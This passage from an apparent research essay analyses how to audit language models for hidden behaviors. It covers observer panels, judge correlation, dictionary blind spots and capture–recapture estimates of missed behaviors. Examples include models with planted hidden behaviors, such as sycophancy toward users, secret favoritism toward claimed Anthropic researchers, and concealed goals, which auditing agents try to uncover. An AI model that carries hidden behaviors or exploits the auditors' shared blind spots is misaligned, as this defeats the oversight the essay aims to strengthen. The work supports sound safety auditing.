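The closest parallel is between a dictionary and one of Fodor's modules. A module never outputs the hypothesis that something is a proton, and Jiang and colleagues' pipeline never produces the hypothesis that a model invents citations if no latent responds to invented citations. In both cases a later stage uses more knowledge but mainly checks the earlier stage's output. A fixed vocabulary limits which findings are possible but doesn't determine which of them will occur, so the results can still be surprising. Jiang and colleagues didn't expect "I hope it is correct" to appear in the responses to math problems, and Millikan's assumptions likewise didn't fix the charges he measured.

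Churchland objected that people can describe the same sensations with different concepts. Similarly, two dictionaries can learn different latents from the same reader's activations. If every auditor used Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, their reports might agree closely while missing the same behaviors, much like the universal dogmatism Churchland described.

A judge model is less like a module, because its prompt can supply background beliefs. An auditor who tells a judge that the target is probably sycophantic may get more reports of sycophancy. But the judges that Alloula and colleagues tested generally kept to their own standards of safety when the prompt defined safety differently, much as people still see the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal after learning that they are equal.

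An auditor could also test a dictionary in the way physicists checked their gravitational-wave results, by training a simple classifier to distinguish the residuals it leaves on the target's answers from those it leaves on the comparison model's answers. If the classifier succeeds on new answers, the dictionary has probably missed part of some difference between the two sets. The test wouldn't show what the difference is, and it can't reveal anything that the reader itself doesn't represent.

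### Where the analogy fails

The classic worry about theory-laden observation is that scientists will find what their theory predicts. Lavoisier had a theory of burning and wanted to know whether it was true, but a reader model has no theory about the target and no stake in the result. An auditor's suspicion of the target doesn't change how Llama 3.3 70B processes the target's answers unless the auditor includes that suspicion in the text. The worry therefore applies less to readers than to judges or to the people who interpret the results. At most, a reader has the low-level kind of theory that comes from training, and the greater risk is that its training never gave it a feature for the behavior.

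An auditor can also inspect the labels in a dictionary, whereas psychologists have no list of everything a person can notice. For example, the auditor can search Goodfire's dictionary for "citation" before starting an audit, but a search helps only if the auditor already has a behavior in mind.

Bruner and Postman's subjects eventually noticed that something was wrong with the cards, but a frozen dictionary describes the same text the same way every time. Somebody has to notice the gap and train or choose another dictionary.

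Replacing a dictionary is easier than retraining a person, and the auditor can apply the new one to old texts. Scientists already reinterpret old records in a similar way. Babylonian astronomers recorded eclipses on clay tablets to predict human affairs, and modern researchers have used those records to study why the earth's days are getting longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Nora Boyd that scientists should keep information about how they collected and processed their data, so that others can undo the processing and repeat it with different assumptions. For an audit, this would mean storing the target's full answers and the prompts that produced them, along with the choice of reader, layer, dictionary and cutoff. An auditor who keeps only the final report can't use a better observer to find what the first one missed.

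## Using several observers together

An auditor who stores the target's answers can have several observers examine them, but then needs a rule for combining their reports. An auditor who wants to miss fewer behaviors should follow up anything that at least one observer reports. Requiring two or more observers to report a behavior gives more certainty that it is real, but also discards real behaviors that only one observer reports.

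### Following up any report or requiring agreement

Suppose three observers each miss 30% of the target's real behaviors and falsely report 5% of behaviors the target doesn't have. If their errors are independent, all three miss a given real behavior with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%, and at least one reports a given absent behavior with probability 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

Now suppose that 10% of the real behaviors are invisible to all three observers, while each still misses 30% overall. Out of 100 behaviors, each observer misses those 10 and another 20 of the remaining 90. If the observers are independent on the remaining 90, all three miss about 90 × (20/90)³ ≈ 1 of them, so together they miss about 11. In general, if k observers each miss a share m of behaviors, including a share s that is invisible to all of them, they jointly miss

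s + (1 − s)((m − s)/(1 − s))ᵏ

A fourth observer would lower the share of cases that all the observers miss from 11.0% to 10.2%, but adding more observers with the same gap cannot lower it below 10%.

| Observers that must report a behavior | Missed, if errors are independent | Missed, if 10% are invisible to all | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 2.7% | 11.0% | 14.3% |
| At least two | 21.6% | 21.4% | 0.7% |
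| All three | 65.7% | 57.7% | 0.01% |

Shared blind spots, the behaviors that no observer in use can detect, quadruple the misses for an auditor who follows up every report. They make little difference to an auditor who requires two reports, who already misses many behaviors because only one observer detects them.

Following up every report creates more work. If the observers can report any of 1,000 behaviors, the target has 20 of them, and the observers' errors are independent, the auditor gets about 19 true findings and 140 false ones. Requiring two observers to agree leaves about 16 true and 7 false. Alternatively, the auditor could have a separate judge check all the reports. If the judge accepts 90% of the true findings and 5% of the false ones, about 18 true and 7 false findings remain, which is more true findings than the agreement rule leaves and the same number of false ones.

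An agreement rule is especially wasteful when the observers differ in kind. In the comparisons of readers and judges, only the reader reported the garbled characters in GPT-OSS-120B's answers, and only the judges reported LLaVA-Next's poor reasoning. If an auditor combines a reader with a judge because they detect different things, requiring them to agree discards the findings that only one of them reports.

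Sheshadri and colleagues found a similar split between two ways of auditing models that had hidden behaviors. With ordinary chat alone, their auditing agent identified excessive deference to users in 17 of 64 runs and a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64. When it also had summaries of Petri transcripts, it identified deference in 41 runs and animal welfare in 37. Across both behaviors, the two methods succeeded almost equally often, in 77 and 78 of 128 runs. If their outcomes were independent, using both methods and following up either report would succeed about 85% of the time, compared with about 36% if both had to agree.

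The agent with the summaries could also chat with the target normally, so it could have matched the other agent on animal welfare. But agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Observers should therefore work separately before the auditor combines their reports.

### What mixed panels have achieved

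Most studies of panels test voting, which is an agreement rule. Their usual measure of independence is the effective number of judges,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. The formula comes from the variance of an average, which shrinks more slowly when the errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, ρ was 0.39, so nine judges counted as 2.2. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as only 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

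The nine judges in that study came from seven model families. They had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The judges all gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time. People may have disagreed with each other on some of the items the judges got wrong, but the judges also shared a tendency to report contradictions where people saw none.

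The same figures show that voting can discard correct answers. At least one judge was right on 949 items, but the majority was right on only 720, a difference of 229. An auditor couldn't recover all 229, because some judges would have been right by luck and the votes don't show which judge to believe, but a finding that only one judge supports is still worth checking.

Kim and colleagues simulated a hiring market that resembles an audit that flags a behavior if any one observer reports it. Each of 20 employers interviewed the quarter of applicants that its language model ranked highest. If the rankings had been random and independent, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none. Some of this overlap is expected, because a weak applicant should rank low with any competent model and some employers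 would have drawn the same model. Still, the share of cases that every observer misses falls much more slowly as observers are added than the independent calculation suggests.

Mixing strong and weak judges gives more independence but not necessarily better verdicts. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* had judges choose the better of two answers, using 400 pairs from RewardBench, a general test of such judgments, and 300 from PKU-SafeRLHF, which concerns safety:

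| Panel | Effective number of judges (RewardBench) | Majority correct (RewardBench) | Majority correct (PKU-SafeRLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 2.8 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| These three and three Gemini models | 1.9 | 90.0% | 67.3% |
| All eleven | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

The eleven judges did best on the safety pairs, but GPT, Claude and Grok averaged 71% there individually, so the vote was barely better than one of them alone. On RewardBench, these three models' errors were the least independent, but their majority verdicts were still the best because they made so few errors. With only a few hundred pairs, differences of one or two points could be due to chance.

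*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that the best single judge roughly matched or beat the whole panel on every dataset. On one dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or estimating each judge's pattern of errors, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost through correlated errors. An earlier study by Pat Verga and others favored panels of smaller models, but according to *Nine Judges*, it compared them with the average judge rather than the best one. An auditor needs labeled examples to identify the best judge, so without them a panel may still protect against choosing a bad one.

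Combining different kinds of observer looks more promising. When Jiang and colleagues searched for properties such as hedging, they compared latents with *dense embeddings*, which represent a whole text as a single list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Combining the two scores worked better than any single method.

Dense embeddings and latents make different mistakes in search, and one example suggests why. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", the dense embeddings returned a text about repetitive loops, while the latents returned one that repeated itself. Dense embeddings mostly match the subject of a text, while latents can detect how it is written. These searches began with a known property, so they don't show how much combining the two methods would help in an open-ended audit.

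*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* proposes a hybrid of latents and language-model summaries but does not test one. Combining the two methods' reports would not have revealed more of the paper's planted behaviors, because both methods found the same one, but it would have covered more of the side effects of fine-tuning than either report alone.

### Estimating what every observer missed

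The overlap between two observers' reports can suggest how many behaviors both missed. Wildlife biologists use a similar method, called *capture–recapture*, to estimate animal populations. They catch, mark, and release some animals, then later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose observer A finds 20 behaviors, observer B finds 15, and 10 appear in both reports. B found 10 of A's 20, so B seems to detect about half of all behaviors. If B's 15 are half, the total is 30:

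N̂ = n₁n₂/m = 20 × 15/10 = 30

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of behaviors each observer found and m is the number they both found. The reports contain 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different behaviors, so about 5 remain unseen. A version by Douglas Chapman that works better with small numbers, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, gives 29.5.

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after several people inspect a program or design (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*). Its estimates tend to be too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute this to assumptions that software development doesn't fully meet. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version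 of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

Estimating the total number of behaviors from the overlap between two observers' findings can give too low a figure, partly because some behaviors are easier to find than others. Suppose a target has 40 obvious behaviors and 40 subtle ones, and two observers each independently find 80% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each finds 36, and they have about 26 in common, so the estimated total is 36 × 36/26 ≈ 50. Together they find about 46 different behaviors, so the estimate implies that only about 4 remain unseen, when the true number is about 34.

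The estimate is too low because B is more likely to find a behavior that A found than one that A missed. This *positive dependence* makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance. Similar training can have the same effect by leading two observers to detect and miss the same things.

Briand, El Emam and colleagues recommend a model that allows some faults to be easier to find than others, and the jackknife estimator. In its simplest form, with k observers, the jackknife takes the total number of behaviors found and adds (k − 1)/k times the number that exactly one observer found. If four observers find 25 behaviors, 12 of them each found by only one observer, the estimate is 25 + ¾ × 12 = 34. Many behaviors found by only one observer therefore suggest that many others remain undetected.

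No version of the estimate can count behaviors that all the observers miss. If the target in the first example had another 100 behaviors that neither A nor B could detect, n₁, n₂ and m would not change, and the estimate would still be 30. A high estimate is therefore a reason to keep looking, but a low one doesn't show that few behaviors remain undetected.

The estimate can also be too high. If the observers describe 3 of the 10 shared behaviors in different words and the auditor counts each of those as two behaviors, m falls to 7 and the estimate rises to 43. The auditor would then believe that about 15 behaviors remained unseen instead of 5. False findings inflate the estimate too, so the auditor should check findings and merge duplicates before counting.

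In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) used capture–recapture to estimate how many actions AI agents had taken when every log had gaps, then compared the estimates with the known totals. Two of the logs recorded the agents' calls, and the experiment interrupted both at the same time. With these two logs alone, the method's 95% interval contained the true number of actions in only 10 of 277 runs, and the estimate was about 54 actions too low on average, in runs of 316 to 353 actions.

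Theodoro then added a record of another kind, which showed what the agents had changed by the end of the run. It missed actions that an agent had later undone or overwritten, but the interruptions didn't affect it. With this record, the interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs. (Another 23 runs had technical faults. Counting them all as failures gives 269 of 300.)

An audit is unlikely to do as well, because descriptions of behaviors are much harder to match than actions with exact identifiers. For auditors, the study most clearly shows that a second observer that fails for different reasons can help far more than one that fails at the same moments. The study also found that the method could go wrong without any visible sign in its results. When Theodoro simulated logs that lost 20% more of the actions missing from the final record, the interval was barely wider than before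 but contained the true number in only 19% of trials.

### Choosing the members

An auditor should first vary the kind of observer, because judges and readers have repeatedly found different things in the same answers. With little extra work, an auditor can also add a second dictionary for the same reader, even one that differs only in its random seed.

Differences in training data matter most when a behavior depends on particular knowledge, such as recent events or a less common language. Lineage is a weaker guide to whether observers will make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that judges based on the same model were more correlated than judges based on different ones on one dataset, but not on RewardBench. In *Nine Judges*, the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies, and keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number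 of independent judges from 2.2 to 1.9. Using several families is still sensible, but the auditor can't assume that their errors are independent.

The auditor should then choose among the candidates by what each adds on planted behaviors. Suppose observer A finds 14 of 20 planted behaviors, and the auditor has two candidates for a second observer:

| Candidate | Behaviors found | Found among A's 6 misses | Found by A or the candidate | Same result as A |
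|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 15 | 4 | 18 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 15 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

B is the better observer to pair with A because it finds four of the six behaviors that A misses. An auditor who chose the observer least similar to A would pick C instead, but C differs from A mostly because it misses behaviors that A finds.

Average correlation can mislead in the same way. In one experiment, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* changed the reference answers so that a group of judges that shared a bias towards one position on the page was wrong more often. The average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 because this group now erred where the other judges didn't. The panel's effective number of judges, calculated by the formula, rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though its majority verdicts became less reliable.

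To build a larger panel, the auditor can start with the observer that finds the most planted behaviors, then repeatedly add the one that finds the most behaviors the panel still misses. With many candidates and only 20 behaviors, some observers will look complementary by luck, so the auditor should test the finished panel on behaviors that weren't used to choose it. The auditor can also run the panel on pairs of models without a planted difference to measure how many false alarms each new member adds.

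### Checking findings and reporting gaps

When one model proposes a finding, a judge from a different model family should check it on new answers, because a related judge may repeat the first model's mistake. But using another company's model is only a partial safeguard. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 all made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent.

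Where possible, the check should rely on something other than a model's opinion. For example, an auditor can test whether a target invents citations by looking them up in a library catalog. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), which used several AI agents to search for software defects, documents three cases in which the agents unanimously supported a wrong finding. Tests can also give wrong results. One program meant to demonstrate a leak in the encryption library wolfSSL detected its own calculation instead. The researchers then added a rule that every such test must measure the behavior of the software being examined.

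If the judge that checks findings rejects a serious one, the auditor should keep it on a separate list, with the answers that led to it, for a person to review. The judge may lack the knowledge to recognize the problem, and a person can read a few answers quickly.

Every audit should include simple measures that don't involve a model. Answer length, word and phrase counts, and searches for tables, links and unusual characters take very little computation, and their errors don't depend on what any observer learned in training. A token count alone would have shown how much shorter the answers became in the model trained on risky financial advice. Counting every five-word phrase in the answers of Tulu-3 and Llama would have found "I hope it is correct" without anyone having to guess it. These measures can't recognize sarcasm or bad medical advice, so they should be used alongside observer models.

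Auditors should report which observers supported each finding and which did not. A disagreement means either that one observer raised a false alarm or that another missed something, and an auditor who finds out which can correct the observer or its pipeline. Auditors should also list the models, dictionaries and prompts they used, the rule for combining the observers' results, and the planted behaviors that the panel failed to find. For example, they might report that two judges and a reader found 16 of 20 planted behaviors and missed all three that developed over several turns of conversation. Readers will then know not to rely on a result of "no manipulation found" for long conversations.

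### Another observer or more prompts

The number of tokens another observer adds depends on its kind. In Jiang and colleagues' comparisons with nine other models, adding the reader to the judge-based method that used fewer tokens would have raised token use by about 14%, while adding the other judge-based method would have more than doubled it. Token prices vary by model, so the difference in price may not match. Returns also diminish quickly. In *Nine Judges*, an average panel of five had 90% of the effective number of judges that all nine had.

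The auditor could spend the same money on more varied prompts. Let e be the share of the target's behaviors that appear in the collected answers, and r the share of those that the observers detect. Then

recall = e × r

Suppose e is 0.4 and r is 0.7, so the audit finds 28% of the behaviors. Adding a second observer that raises r to 0.85 would increase this to 34%, while using prompts that raise e to 0.6 would increase it to 42%. But if e is 0.9 and r is 0.4, the audit finds 36%. A second observer that raises r to 0.6 would increase this to 54%, while even perfect prompts would increase it only to 40%.

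Current evidence suggests that the choice of prompts often limits what an audit can detect. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, the agent did best with tools that generated many varied inputs, and worse with tools that gave access to the target's activations. For example, one target gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. An agent that never claimed to work there would see nothing unusual, and none of the tools that used activations helped.

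The agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of this model when a tool had the target write the users' messages. The target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the target treated people from different AI companies. More observers of the original answers could not have found the favoritism, because it wasn't in those answers.

Planted behaviors can show an auditor whether it is more urgent to improve how evidence is collected or how it is analyzed. For each planted behavior that the panel misses, someone who knows what to look for should read the collected answers. If the behavior appears in them, the auditor needs a better observer or a pipeline that loses less information. If it doesn't, the auditor needs different prompts, longer conversations or access to the model's internals.
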